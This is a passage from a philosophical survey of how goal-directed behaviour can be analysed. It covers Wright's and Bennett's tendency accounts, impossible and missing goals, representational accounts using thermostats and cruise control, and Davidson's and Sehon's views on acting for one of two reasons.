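Charles Taylor (not the Taylor who debated Rosenblueth and Wiener) had made a similar proposal in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). In his view, purposive behaviour occurs because it is required for the goal in that situation. Koons credits Taylor and Wright with the same two clauses, but Taylor's "required" is stricter than Wright's "tends". Suppose a fox could leave a barn by the door or by a gap in the wall. Neither exit is required, because the other would do, yet the fox uses the door in order to get out, which Wright's wording allows. Taylor's wording, however, makes the act depend on the agent's present situation. A rat that turns left in every maze because left turns usually lead to food might satisfy Wright, but it would satisfy Taylor only if its turns depended on where the food was.

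Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, built on Taylor's idea and turned it into a law about a particular animal. He called an animal "A/G" when it is so placed and so constructed that if it soon does A, it will shortly afterwards reach G. The animal has G as a goal if it obeys this law:

For any act A, whenever the animal is A/G, it does A if it physically can.

An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would. Wright's clauses each concern one type of act, whereas this law covers everything the animal might do to reach G, so it includes plasticity. It also handles the welcome side effect that caused trouble for Ackoff's account. A woman who walks to the shop for milk gets exercise, which she values. But if exercise were her goal this morning, she would also take the long way round and refuse a lift. If she would do neither, the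 law does not hold for her with exercise as G.

No animal obeys the law as it stands. Bennett pointed out that he could arrange for an animal to get G only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would not do so, because it would have no information that this would work. He therefore changed the law to say that the animal does A when it *registers* that it is A/G, where believing is one kind of registering. *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives a further version, which depends on a condition of the animal. An animal is acting with G as its goal if it is in a condition in which it always does whatever it thinks will achieve G. Hunger might be such a condition, so a cat that has just gorged need not have food as its goal.

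Bennett then had to say what it is for an animal to act on a mistake, and he did so using what he called a comparison set. Suppose a cat pounces on rustling leaves. The comparison set contains environments that are relevantly similar to this one, given the cat's senses, and in which it can actually do something to get food. The cat's movement would probably have got it food in such an environment, so its pounce can count as hunting for food, whereas the definition by signals implied that it was hunting leaves. The word "probably" allows for errors in movement.

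### How a tendency could explain an act

The tendency exists before the act, so Wright's second clause does not require a later event to cause an earlier one. But it is not obvious how a general fact about pawing and doors could make a particular dog paw.

According to Koons, the philosopher Ruth Millikan thought the clause had to refer to the past, so that the present act occurs because earlier acts of that type tended to bring about G. Wright rejected this change. Koons defends him, arguing that a tendency is a timeless fact about causes and chances, and that such facts can help explain particular events. Even if this is right, the tendency must have come to affect this dog somehow, and the familiar ways for that to happen involve earlier instances.

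Learning is one such route. A dog paws at a door, the door opens, and the dog paws more readily the next time. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. Ringen (1985), in *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology*, argues that some behaviour of this kind is goal-directed on Wright's analysis, although he adds that our ordinary treatment of some difficult cases suggests that goals are closely connected with belief and desire. Natural selection is another route, since animals inherit mechanisms that helped their ancestors survive. *"Why" Functions* gives a more general pattern, which also covers artefacts and cultural practices, in which a consequence can explain why an item is there if selection favoured the item over alternatives for having that consequence.

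Bennett's law also needs such backing, because a "whenever" statement can be true by accident. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett imagines a man called Joe who hates about forty of the cities he knows. These happen to be exactly the ones whose governments have a ward system, but Joe has a separate reason for hating each. The generalisation about wards is true, but it explains none of his hatreds and gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city. In the same way, an animal could contain many mechanisms that merely happen to get it food. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) admitted that he had completely overlooked this in his 1976 book.

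Bennett fixed this by requiring that evolution or individual learning make the pattern more than a coincidence. If an animal's ancestors kept a range of mechanisms because those mechanisms got them food, the animal probably has others that do the same. If it can learn how to get food, it has probably picked up methods we have not yet seen. Either fact gives us some reason to predict that an animal we have watched climb and swim for food will also dig for it. Bennett held that nothing explains behaviour unless it could have supported a prediction.

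Past success explains gambling poorly. A woman who has bought a lottery ticket every week for thirty years and never won has no winnings to explain today's purchase. Her purchases have reliably produced only a slip of paper and, perhaps, a few days of pleasant anticipation. If past results explain her habit, the anticipation is the best candidate, so the definition implies that she buys tickets to look forward to the draw. That may be true of some people, but somebody who finds the wait tedious and wants only the money could have bought just as many tickets. Other people's wins might help explain her purchase, but presumably only because she has heard of them and formed beliefs about her own chances.

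### Goals with no successes behind them

Koons objects that on Millikan's account of biological functions, a new adaptation has no function when it first appears, because it has not yet helped anything to reproduce. Likewise, a newly invented widget that works exactly as its designer planned has no function until its success leads to copies. If we apply the account to acts, the first performance of an act has no goal. But when a child pulls a tablecloth for the first time to bring a cake within reach, getting the cake is as much her goal as it will be the second time.

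A defender can describe the act more broadly. The child has pulled blankets and strings before, and whatever was on the end came with them. Bennett accepts that an animal can reach a new method by generalising from old ones, or by trial and error in its imagination. He also considers an offspring that acquires a new goal through an improbable set of mutations. Selection cannot explain its pursuit of that goal, since no ancestor had it, but Bennett argues that we could still use the goal to explain some of its behaviour if it can learn from experience. However, this explanation assumes that the animal has used the method before or has something to generalise from, so it does not cover the offspring's first movement towards its new goal.

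Broader descriptions help with some missing goals more than others. Digging in promising hills sometimes produces gold, so a prospector digging in a promising but barren hill is doing something with the right tendency. Bennett's comparison set also includes hills that look like the prospector's and contain gold. Both definitions can therefore allow that he is digging for gold, which Ackoff's conditions could not. Chemists who search for an element that does not exist are a harder case. Their methods have led to other elements, but that success would explain a search for some new element, not for the particular one they are looking for.

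Impossible goals are the hardest case. Nissen (1983) raised them as an objection to Wright in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior*. If nothing could bring about G, no act tends to bring it about, so the first clause is false. The second clause is then false too, since no act occurs because of a tendency it does not have. The definition therefore implies that nobody ever tried to square the circle. The same problem arises for goals that only the laws of nature rule out, such as flying a spaceship faster than light. Ehring (1986) also discusses impossible goals in *Teleology and impossible goals*.

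Attempts at impossible constructions refute the assumption that an act must really tend to produce its goal. Describing such an attempt more broadly, as drawing lines and arcs in search of a construction, doesn't save the assumption. Acts of that kind often do produce a construction, but a description that broad no longer distinguishes trying to trisect an angle from trying to square the circle.

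Bennett's comparison set does not help here either. A straightedge and compass cannot square a circle in any environment, however similar to the geometers' own, so the set is empty. Saying that their method would have worked in a member of that set is therefore uninformative. His simpler formula, that an agent does whatever it thinks will achieve G, does fit the geometers, but it replaces the real tendency with what they thought. Nissen denied that Wright's kind of explanation applies to intentional human action at all.

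### Flies, food and small dark things

Bennett discusses an animal that catches flies but sometimes takes in a windblown piece of bark about the size and shape of a fly. Suppose the animal is a frog and that, until today, every small dark moving thing within its reach has been a fly and every fly has been food. Its snapping has then caught flies, caught small dark moving things and obtained food on exactly the same occasions. All three outcomes meet the first clause equally well, so we have to use the second clause to choose between them.

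A defender of Wright can point out that "because" distinguishes between things that always occur together. If a heavy red lorry breaks a bridge, its weight explains the collapse, but its colour does not. Koons makes the related general point that causal statements are intensional, meaning that replacing one description of a thing with another can make a true statement false. The frog's ancestors survived because their prey nourished them, not because it was dark. The second clause therefore favours food over small dark things, a distinction that could not be drawn by comparing frequencies.

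Snapping gets a frog food, which gives it energy, keeps it alive and lets it breed. Each of these outcomes helps to explain why frogs snap, but breeding explains it best, since a well-fed frog that left no offspring passed nothing on. If we explain acts by natural selection, the frog snaps in order to breed. It also hides and basks in order to breed, so the definition gives all these acts the same goal and does not identify what is special about snapping.

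When an act is learned, the effect that explains it tends to lie at the opposite end of the chain. A frog that learns to snap presumably learns from what it tastes or feels straight afterwards, so the taste would explain its snapping better than nourishment would. The goal then depends on which history we use to explain the act, and Wright's clause does not specify one.

Sometimes two outcomes both help explain a behaviour. Suppose a baby's parents have always cuddled and fed him at the same time, and he found both rewarding. He has learned to cry because crying brings milk and because it brings a cuddle. When he cries tonight, his history is the same whether he wants the milk, the cuddle or both.

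Bennett replies that we should look at the rest of the animal's behaviour. If it has other ways of catching flies but passes up every other chance to eat bark, that is evidence that eating flies is a fairly permanent goal and eating bark is not, so it took in the bark by mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued that we can identify such mistakes only by appealing to what evolution designed the animal to do. Bennett thinks that how the animal interacts with its surroundings could be enough.

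The same method applies to more complicated goals, but requires a good deal of evidence. A monkey that gives an alarm call might want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. Showing that it sometimes calls when they are all in trees already is not enough to establish the more complicated goal, since it might want them to stay there. Bennett would credit the monkey with that goal only if it called in a range of situations where the others could use the information in different ways, and if those situations had nothing simpler in common. He doubted that anyone would ever find such evidence for a nonhuman animal.

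Bennett's method can separate two outcomes if one occurs without the other at some point in the animal's life. If they always occur together, he accepts that there may be no fact about which is the goal. He agrees with Dennett that when no evidence could settle which of two beliefs an animal has, we should not insist that one of them is correct. That seems acceptable for the frog but less so for the baby, who could surely want only milk tonight even if milk and cuddles have always come together. The method also identifies fairly permanent goals, but an animal that usually chases flies for food may still chase one in play.

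### Ice in a crevice

Wright's clauses also admit some things that have no goals. Koons describes ice that keeps a crevice in a rock open. The ice is there partly because it tends to keep the crevice open, so it meets both clauses. Fast water in a channel also meets them, because it stops silt from settling and slowing the flow. Koons responds by adding a condition to his definition of functions. Something has a proper function only if it belongs to a system of functions that mostly support one another, and such systems must exist partly because of that harmony. Organisms can meet this condition, unlike ice. The condition is plausible for organs, but a person can act for a goal that conflicts with nearly everything else in their life.

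Bennett's own safeguard, the unity condition, concerns behaviour directly. It allows us to explain a set of episodes by a goal only if no single mechanical generalisation covers the same set. A thermostat fails this condition because one rule, that its switch closes at 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens at 70, covers everything we might explain by saying that it wants the room at 68. A sea creature that waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical fails for the same reason. But an animal that runs, digs, swims or keeps still, guided by various sights, smells and sounds, may meet the condition, because these episodes may have nothing in common except that they tend to get it food.

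The ice fails the unity condition because one simple physical process accounts for it. But the condition may exclude too much. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that it implies an animal with only one way of catching flies does not catch them for a purpose. Bennett replied that if one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, we have no strong intuition that the animal is pursuing a goal. He added that an animal that responds in one way to many different clues does meet the condition. He also treated the condition as a matter of degree, so a system with a few mechanisms may be a borderline case. On this view, the frog may have no goal in snapping if a single reflex controls it.

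### Whether the explanation is causal

Philosophers disagree about what kind of explanation Wright's second clause describes. Nahas distinguishes two readings, both with some support in Wright's papers. On the first, a consequence can explain an act only by being a cause. Natural selection fits this reading because the relevant consequences are past ones. A circle of causes also fits it. According to what Nahas calls the autonomy theory, an organism's activities keep it in existence, and its existence makes those activities possible, so its self-maintenance is both a cause and an effect.

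The circular version stays close to ordinary causation, but it makes it hard to identify the right goal. If the only goal is continued existence, it is difficult to explain why people smoke or whistle, or why salmon exhaust themselves swimming upriver to spawn. Some supporters therefore extend the idea to habits, which sustain themselves because performing an action makes it easier to repeat. Nahas objects that the goal of any action would then be the ability to repeat it. Someone who waves at a waiter wants to get the waiter's attention, not to preserve the ability to wave.

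On the other reading, goals explain acts in their own right, and we cannot translate the explanation into causal terms. Nahas connects this with the work of the philosopher Denis Walsh, who holds that an agent's means depend on its goal roughly as effects depend on causes. If the goal changed and everything else stayed the same, the means would change too. This test gives a good answer in many cases. If the woman on her way to the baker had wanted a newspaper instead, she would have gone to the newsagent. But the test requires us to imagine her with a different goal, and a reductive analysis was supposed to tell us what it is to have one goal rather than another.

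Bennett also argued in 1990 that explanations by goals are not causal. He accepted that physical causes probably account for every movement an animal makes, but thought that goals reveal patterns that physiological explanations would leave out. Suppose a predator threatens an animal. Someone who knows the animal's goals may be able to predict that it will do something to improve its chances of escape, without knowing whether it will climb a tree or lie still. A physiologist who knows roughly how its brain works may predict climbing movements, without knowing whether it will hold on tightly enough to get away. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett preferred to set aside the question of causation.

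If "because" need not be causal, however, Wright's clause may admit even more things without goals. Nahas discusses the philosopher Elliott Sober's example of the equal numbers of males and females in many species. When one sex is rarer, parents who produce more of it have an advantage, so the ratio moves back towards one to one. The equilibrium explains why the population ends up there whatever its starting ratio, and we need not trace the particular causes. Nahas classes this explanation as neither causal nor teleological. We can explain in much the same way why a marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl. To exclude the marble, a defender of the non-causal reading could require the outcome to explain the act as a *goal* and not merely as an equilibrium, but the definition would then use the word it was supposed to explain.

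## Fixing the goal by what the agent represents

Several of the definitions so far gave the right answer only when they relied on what the agent thought. The gambler blows on the dice because he thinks it will bring a six, and the geometers drew whatever they thought might square the circle. Perhaps we should relate the act to a state inside the agent that represents the outcome, rather than to the outcome itself. That state exists before the act, so it can help to cause the act in the ordinary way, whether or not the outcome occurs.

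People use the word "goal" for the outcome to which an action is directed, and also for the mental state that might direct the action to that outcome. *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* separates these two senses and treats the first as the everyday one. A representational account uses the mental state to explain why the action is directed to that outcome.

### Belief and desire

Taylor gave an account of this kind in his 1950 rejoinder, after Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that he had criticised their conception of purpose without offering his own. He adapted Ducasse's definition, in which a desire for an outcome and a belief about how to bring it about jointly cause the act.

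Taylor used "belief" very broadly. If a man's chair collapses under him, we may say that he believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about it. Taylor allowed desires to be tacit in the same way. This lets the account cover habitual acts, but it makes Ducasse's verdict on the squirrel less secure. A squirrel may well believe, in Taylor's sense, that a nut will stay where it was left, though this falls far short of believing that the nut will prevent starvation next winter.

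The account deals well with unwelcome side effects. In *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, Adams and Mele discuss the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a sniper who fires at the enemy, knowing that the shot will alert them. He has no desire to alert them, so alerting them is not his goal. Harman thought that the sniper nevertheless alerts them intentionally. Adams and Mele reply that, even if he does, this is partly because he intended something else, such as shooting the enemy.

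Woodfield's 1976 theory is more ambitious, as he hoped to show what all teleological statements have in common. He divided theories of teleology into externalist ones, which identify goal-directed behaviour by its outward form alone, and internalist ones, which also refer to processes inside the agent. His own theory is internalist. Roughly, an agent S does B in order to bring about G if S does B because S believes that B contributes to G and that G is good. Statements about biological functions have a similar structure without the belief. For example, the heart's beating contributes to circulation, and circulation is good for the animal.

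Critics replied that "good" changes its meaning, since it seems to mean "desired" in the analysis of purposes and "beneficial" in the analysis of functions. A smoker's next cigarette is good only in the first sense. The critics also denied that people desire all their goals. Someone may return a lost wallet out of duty while wishing to keep it. A defender can count whatever moves a person to act, including a sense of duty, as a desire. But "desire" then means little more than "the state that gives an act its goal", which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

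### A setting on a dial

The philosopher Frederick Adams applied the same approach to machines in 1979, as did Roger Faber in 1986. *Teleology* explains that, on Adams's view, a feedback system needs an internal representation of its target but does not need signals from it. The position of a thermostat's dial can serve as this representation.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* describes how this works in a car's cruise control. A sensor, the speedometer, converts the turning of the wheels into an electrical signal. A comparator compares this signal with a second signal that represents the speed the driver has chosen. The difference, called the error, controls an effector that adjusts the throttle. Suppose the driver chooses 100 kilometres an hour and the car is doing 94. The error is 6, so the throttle opens further and the car speeds up until the error is close to zero.

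Adams and Mele apply a model with the same origins to human action. An intention serves as the setting, guiding and sustaining the body's movements, and perception serves as the speedometer, monitoring their progress.

In this model, the actual goal need not be a cause or effect of anything. Suppose the car reaches a hill so steep that it can go no faster than 80 with the throttle fully open. The error stays at 20 and the car never reaches 100, but the second signal still represents 100. We can therefore say what the system is failing to do, and by how much, without comparing it with other cars on other hills.

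The same model can accommodate an absent goal-object. The person who reaches in the dark for a glass that is in the kitchen gets no signals from the glass, so the definition by signals from a target could not handle this case. But when the person touches a book, it does not feel like the glass they have in mind, and they keep searching. The mismatch guides the search, and it requires only a representation and something to compare with it. Likewise, the prospector in the barren hill inspects each shovelful, finds that it is not what he is looking for, and keeps digging. A cat that pounces on rustling leaves has made a mistake if the state guiding its pounce represents a mouse.

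The account needs an addition for goals whose objects have never existed, since nobody can have acquired a representation of such an object by encountering it. The natural explanation is that agents build complex representations out of simpler ones. A chemist who can think about elements and atomic weights, both of which are real, can think about an element with a particular atomic weight whether or not that element exists.

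Fixing the goal by what the agent represents also works for impossible goals. To square a circle of radius 1, a geometer has to construct a square whose side is √π, or about 1.77245. If he constructs a side of 1.77, his square's area is 3.1329 and the circle's is about 3.1416, so he can discover that he has failed and try again. His representation combines ordinary parts ("square", "equal in area", "with straightedge and compass") that cannot all be satisfied together.

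But this answer limits what the content of a representation can be. Philosophers sometimes identify the content of a thought with the set of possible situations in which it would be true. No possible situation contains a squared circle or a general method of trisecting angles using those instruments, so both thoughts would have the empty set as their content, and the two projects would have the same goal. To distinguish the goals, the content must depend on how the parts of the thought fit together, as the meaning of a sentence depends on the arrangement of its words.

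### Seeking a unicorn

If Anna catches a unicorn, there is a unicorn that she catches, but she can seek a unicorn without there being one that she seeks. Because "Anna catches a unicorn" and "Anna seeks a unicorn" have the same grammar, we can mistake seeking for a relation between Anna and an animal, and then ask where that animal is.

In 1956 the philosopher W. V. Quine removed the temptation by expanding verbs such as "hunt" and "seek". To seek a thing is to try to find it, so we can set out the two sentences as follows, where "∃*x*" means "there is some *x* such that":

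- Anna catches a unicorn: ∃*x* (*x* is a unicorn, and Anna catches *x*).
- Anna seeks a unicorn: Anna tries to make it true that ∃*x* (*x* is a unicorn, and Anna finds *x*).

In the second sentence, the claim that there is a unicorn is part of what Anna tries to make true, but the speaker does not assert it. The sentence also leaves open which unicorn would do. Most searches are like this. A prospector, for example, wants some gold but has no particular nugget in mind.

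Some searchers have a particular thing in mind, even though it does not exist. In the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet that Urbain Le Verrier had proposed inside the orbit of Mercury to account for irregularities in Mercury's motion. Finding some other planet would not have satisfied them. We can still include the claim of existence in the description of what they tried to do, by saying that they tried to make it true that they found a planet that orbited inside Mercury's path and caused those irregularities.

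Quine's expansion shows why the sentence about Anna can be true in a world without unicorns, but not what makes it true. It also contains the word "tries", which a reductive analysis cannot use. The representational account has to replace that word with a description of a state that has the right content and controls what Anna does.

### Whether a thermostat represents anything

We may doubt that a dial represents anything to the thermostat. A person can read the dial to learn which temperature the thermostat is set to maintain, but a person can also learn a tree's age from its rings, and the tree does not have that age as a goal. *Teleology* points out that the account needs more than a dial someone can read, because the people who developed the account wanted a machine's goal to belong to the machine, independently of anyone who interprets it. They also meant literally that such machines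 have goals, whereas Woodfield thought that talk of their goals extends our talk about minds by analogy. Ducasse would presumably have been more critical, since he blamed the disrepute of teleological explanation on people who had invented an agent, with beliefs and desires, purely to explain the case before them.

A representation of a missing goal has to be about something that does not exist. Philosophers call the capacity of thoughts to be about things "intentionality", and Brentano took it to distinguish minds from everything else. If he was right, either thermostats have something like minds or they do not really represent anything.

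Against Brentano, the philosopher George Molnar argued that physical powers such as solubility also have intentionality, because they can be directed at outcomes that never occur. On this view a thermostat would easily qualify, but so would an electron, as Molnar accepted. His view therefore doesn't help with the third test, excluding things that have no goals. *Teleology* also endorses an objection from the philosopher Anna Marmodoro, that a power strives to bring about its outcome, whereas one can have a belief about an object without striving for it. Representing an outcome is likewise not enough for having it as a goal, since a person who dreads losing her job represents that outcome vividly without aiming at it.

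A better reply for Adams is to accept that a dial represents in only a very thin sense, and to explain that sense in terms of what the dial does. The dial's position sets the temperature at which the heating switches off, and the rest of the mechanism responds to that position. A tree's rings do not control its growth in this way.

### Where a circle threatens

Ehring argued in 1984 that appealing to inner representations leads to circularity. The charge is serious because avoiding circularity was the main reason for not simply accepting Ducasse's definition.

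An account of goals could become circular if it identified the representation that gives the goal as "the one that represents the goal". We can instead identify it by its causal role. A cruise control has one signal for the car's actual speed and another for the chosen speed. When the two differ, the system changes the car's speed, and with it the first signal, until they match, while the second signal stays the same. A thermometer works the other way round, because its reading changes to match the room's temperature. Adams and Mele mark a similar contrast in language when they note that a sentence in the optative mood, which expresses a wish, can give the content of a goal. "May the room be at 20 degrees" is an example. Adams answered Ehring in 1986, and Adams and Mele add that critics who overlook the different forms of feedback can misjudge what feedback models can explain.

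The circle is harder to avoid when we ask what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Adams and Mele favour the philosopher Fred Dretske's answer, which starts from information. A state of a prospector's brain carries the information that there is gold in the pan if it occurs only when there is gold there. Adams and Mele explain that information in this technical sense cannot be false. Representing something must therefore involve more than carrying information, because representations can be false. If pyrite (fool's gold) produces the same state, the state carries only the information that there is gold or pyrite. If the state also represented only that, a prospector who filled his sack with pyrite would have made no mistake.

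Dretske therefore added that a state represents gold if its function is to indicate gold. The state can acquire this function through learning, when it comes to control the person's movements because it indicated gold in the past. If pyrite later triggers the state, the state misrepresents the pyrite as gold and so fails to perform its function, just as a heart can fail to pump blood.

But "function" is a teleological word, so Dretske's answer is circular unless we can define functions without mentioning goals. If a thing's function is just an effect that explains, through learning or natural selection, why the thing is there, the account can remain reductive. *Teleology* defends the opposite view, that a thing has a function only by contributing to some system's goal. On that view Dretske's answer is circular, because goals depend on representations, representations on functions, and functions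 on goals. The historical definition seems better for anyone who wants a reduction, but it brings back the difficulties about first successes that arose for Wright's clauses. They are less severe here, because only the simple parts of a representation need a history of their own.

Barandiaran and Rama offer an explanation of error that does not rely on evolutionary selection. They apply it to a well-known mistake in which an infant who has found a toy several times at place A watches someone hide it at place B and reaches for A again. They attribute the mistake to a lack of coordination among the infant's goals and its patterns of perceiving and moving. This may be a good description of what goes wrong, but it explains error partly in terms of goals, so using it to define goals would be circular.

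### What the inner state stands for

Even without circularity, the multiple-goals problem returns as a question about the content of the representation. Suppose somebody sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and leaves a candle burning beneath it. The metal strip that senses the temperature warms to 20, the heating switches off, and the room stays at 14. The thermostat has failed if the dial represents a temperature of the room, but it has succeeded if the dial represents a temperature of the strip. The dial plays the same role in the mechanism on either reading, and it is hard to see what in the thermostat could support the first reading, which we favour because we wanted a warm room.

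People are in a better position because their representations can be more exact than anything in their behaviour. *Teleology* describes someone who believes that George Orwell wrote *1984* but does not believe that Eric Blair did, although Orwell and Blair were the same man. Similarly, a collector who has never heard of Eric Blair may write to a dealer to get Orwell's autograph. Every letter that would get her Orwell's autograph would also get her Blair's, but only the first description gives her goal as she sees it. Representations have the advantage that they can distinguish even outcomes that always occur together, which a causal relation between the letter and the autograph could not do.

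Representations can also leave details out. *Teleology* gives the example of thinking that a pint pot is somewhere on the bar without thinking of it in any particular place. Someone who wants a vegetarian restaurant may be equally content with any of five, so their goal is not any particular one of them. But not just any restaurant will do, even though every vegetarian restaurant is a restaurant. A correct analysis should identify a goal exactly as specific as the agent's own, and the content of the state guiding the behaviour seems to be the right kind of thing to provide it.

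Animals fall somewhere between the collector and the thermostat. The state that guides a crouching cat may represent a mouse, some prey or a small moving thing, and the cat cannot tell us which. This is a narrower question than the one on which Braithwaite's definition failed. If the state does not represent cream, then the cat is not crouching to get cream, even if it would readily drink some.

### Explicit and implicit goals

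So far, the account has had to cover both prospectors and thermostats. In 2012 the philosopher Michael Trestman proposed that two notions are involved. Explicit goal-directedness involves representing a goal state, while implicit goal-directedness is purely causal and is roughly plastic and persistent behaviour that converges on one result. A chicken that pecks at a grain wherever the grain lies has it as an implicit goal. A mechanical chicken that always pecks the same spot does not, although a single peck from each might look the same.

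An animal's explicit goal can differ from the goal its behaviour is directed at in the causal sense. Trestman discusses a hawk whose explicit goal is to please a master who is missing. The hawk's flight may still converge on its prey, because that convergence does not depend on the master. He also distinguishes both kinds of goal from evolutionary function, since a behaviour may have evolved to produce a result without being directed at it in the causal sense.

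Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes true goals, which regulate what the agent does as a setting regulates a control system, from mere functions of behaviour, which the agent's mind does not represent and which do not regulate what the agent does. *Two kinds of purposive action* instead distinguishes acts done without awareness of reasons from acts done because the agent is aware of reasons, and argues that they need different models of explanation. An infant reaching for a cup might represent the cup without being aware of a reason for reaching. Okasha notes that in the study of animal minds, "goal-directed behaviour" already means behaviour that results from a mental representation of a goal state, so even a bacterium that steered well would not qualify.

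Adams and Mele hope eventually to have a single model of all goal-directed behaviour, modified for different types of system. Nothing rules this out, but the missing-goal problem gives little reason to insist on it. The hardest cases, such as unicorns and squared circles, arise only for agents that can combine representations. Trestman himself thinks that a system could probably have a goal that the laws of nature forbid only if it represented that goal. A bacterium fails in simpler ways, such as swimming towards food that has just gone, and a causal account may be enough for such cases.

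A drawback of the division is that implicit goals have no content to settle which of several outcomes is the goal. If a bacterium's movements converge equally well on sugar and on the places where sugar is usually found, we can perhaps accept that no further fact settles which one it is after. This is harder to accept about the cat at the mousehole. If the cat is waiting for a mouse and not for cream, the difference must lie in something it represents, even though it has no beliefs it could put into words.

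## Agents who have two goals and act for one

*Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values* (Löhrer 2016) takes from Alfred Mele the case of Al, who mows his lawn early one morning. Al wants to mow it some time this week, and he believes this morning suits his schedule. He also wants to get back at his neighbour, who recently woke him by starting her own mower at dawn, and he believes mowing now would do that. But he mows for only one of these reasons.

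Like the woman who needed both bread and stamps, Al has two desires that favour the same act, so we could know everything he wants and believes and still not know his goal. If one of these desires gives the mowing its goal, it must be connected to the mowing in a way that the other is not.

### Davidson's argument from two reasons

In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the connection between a reason and the act done for it is causal. Many philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an act by making sense of it, not by causing it. Davidson agreed that reasons make sense of acts. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. But he thought that a reason must also cause the act in order to explain it.

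Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, sets out the argument using one of Davidson's examples. A man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks exercise will help. All of this could be true even if he is exercising only to please his doctor. Saying that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight adds something, and Davidson thought the best account of this addition was that the desire and belief caused the exercise. On this account, Al mowed for revenge if his desire for revenge, together with his belief about the noise, caused him to mow.

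Ducasse had already required belief and desire to cause the act jointly. Davidson added the argument that, without this requirement, we cannot distinguish the reason Al acted on from one he merely had. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it succeeds only if nobody has a better account of the difference.

Several earlier definitions used a causal relation between the act and its outcome, such as whether mowing tends to annoy neighbours. Davidson instead uses one between the desire and the act, so Al can have mowed for revenge even if the neighbour is away and hears nothing. The goal is the content of the desire that caused the act.

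For Davidson, causation holds between events however we describe them, and the laws behind it use only physical vocabulary. Löhrer objects that the theory therefore implies that some physical cause corresponds to Al's reason, but cannot single out which reason it was. A causalist (someone who holds that reasons are causes) can reply that the theory was meant to explain what makes revenge Al's reason, not how to find out. This reply is fair, but it requires "caused" to pick out the right desire, at least in principle.

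### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself later described a case in which a person's desire and belief cause a movement without making it purposive. A climber wants to be rid of the second man on his rope and believes that he could achieve this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands loosen involuntarily. His desire and belief caused the very movement that he thought would rid him of the man, but he did not let go in order to drop him, or for any other purpose.

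The same looseness can assign the wrong goal to an act that does have one. Suppose that Al lies awake thinking that mowing at dawn would serve his neighbour right. At five he gives up on sleep, sees from his calendar that the rest of the week is full, and mows for that reason alone. If he had not been brooding on revenge, he would have slept until nine and missed his chance. His desire for revenge is therefore one of the causes of his mowing, although he isn't mowing for revenge. The causal relation between desire and act admits too many desires, just as relations between act and outcome admit too many outcomes.

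Causalists usually respond that the desire must cause the act "in the right way", but it is difficult to say what that way is. Mele imagined agents with a brain mechanism that lets through commands to the muscles if they come directly from an intention, but blocks them if they come from nervousness the intention has produced. The climber's hands would then stay closed. Löhrer replies that this excludes too much, since people in a competition or an exam sometimes do their best only because the intention to do well has made them nervous. Mele's defenders could answer that a runner's nervousness strengthens a command that the intention has already produced, whereas the climber's nervousness produces the command instead.

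Another possible addition is that the desire must keep guiding the movement, as a cruise control's setting keeps controlling the throttle. If the rope snagged on the climber's glove, a murderous climber would shake it free, but a merely frightened one would not. Al's brooding got him out of bed but does not affect where he steers the mower or when he stops. Guidance seems to be a large part of what it means for a desire to cause an act "in the right way". It is less helpful for acts that are over in an instant, and it may not distinguish between two desires that would lead Al to steer the mower along the same path.

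Davidson thought it hopeless to try to specify the causes fully. Löhrer adds that "right" is an evaluative word with no place in a scientific account of causes, and that a causal chain can be deviant only by comparison with what somebody intended or expected. This is a serious problem for a reductive analysis, because if "the right way" just means whatever way makes Al's desire the one he acted on, the definition is circular. Capraru, in *Why are people often rational?*, is more hopeful and suggests there are probably several suitable types of causal chain, some for deliberate acts and others for habitual ones, but does not try to specify them.

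### Sehon's non-causal answer

The philosopher Scott Sehon rejects the assumption that only a cause could distinguish the goal an agent acts for from another goal the agent has. On his view, "Al mowed in order to annoy his neighbour" specifies the state of affairs Al directed his behaviour towards, not what caused the behaviour. We identify that state of affairs by finding the goal that makes the best sense of Al.

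Sehon gives two principles for working out which goal an agent acted for. We should look for a goal that the act is an optimally appropriate means of achieving, and for the most valuable goal at which the act could be directed. Both principles rely on a workable theory of the agent's circumstances and state of mind, and that theory has to make sense of the agent's life as a whole. In Löhrer's example, Sally presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes a philosophy paper that is due immediately. Pressing the key is an excellent way to delete the file, but Sally cares about the paper and isn't impulsive, so it makes more sense to suppose that she was trying to save it and made a mistake.

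Al's two goals both satisfy the first principle, because mowing now is a good way to achieve either. The second principle supports whichever goal he values more, but people sometimes act on the lesser of two reasons. Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro hold that the reason for an act is the one that makes most sense of it. Capraru similarly objects that this view greatly overstates how rational we are, since we procrastinate and drink too much.

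Sehon therefore also considers what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Stoutland, in *Common sense psychology and scientific explanation*, reports his test, which is to ask whether the agent would still have acted if the act had served one goal but harmed the other. Sehon also holds that the agent would have done something else if the goal had required it. Walden, in *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's book of that name, applies this to Telemachus, who travelled to Sparta to find his father and would have gone to Troy if finding him had required that. For Al, the tests might look like this:

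| Change in circumstances | Al, if he is out for revenge | Al, if he is following his schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour is away all week | Stays in bed | Mows |
| He is busy this morning but free tomorrow, when she will be away | Mows | Waits until tomorrow |
| She sleeps through mowers but not trumpets | Plays a trumpet | Mows |

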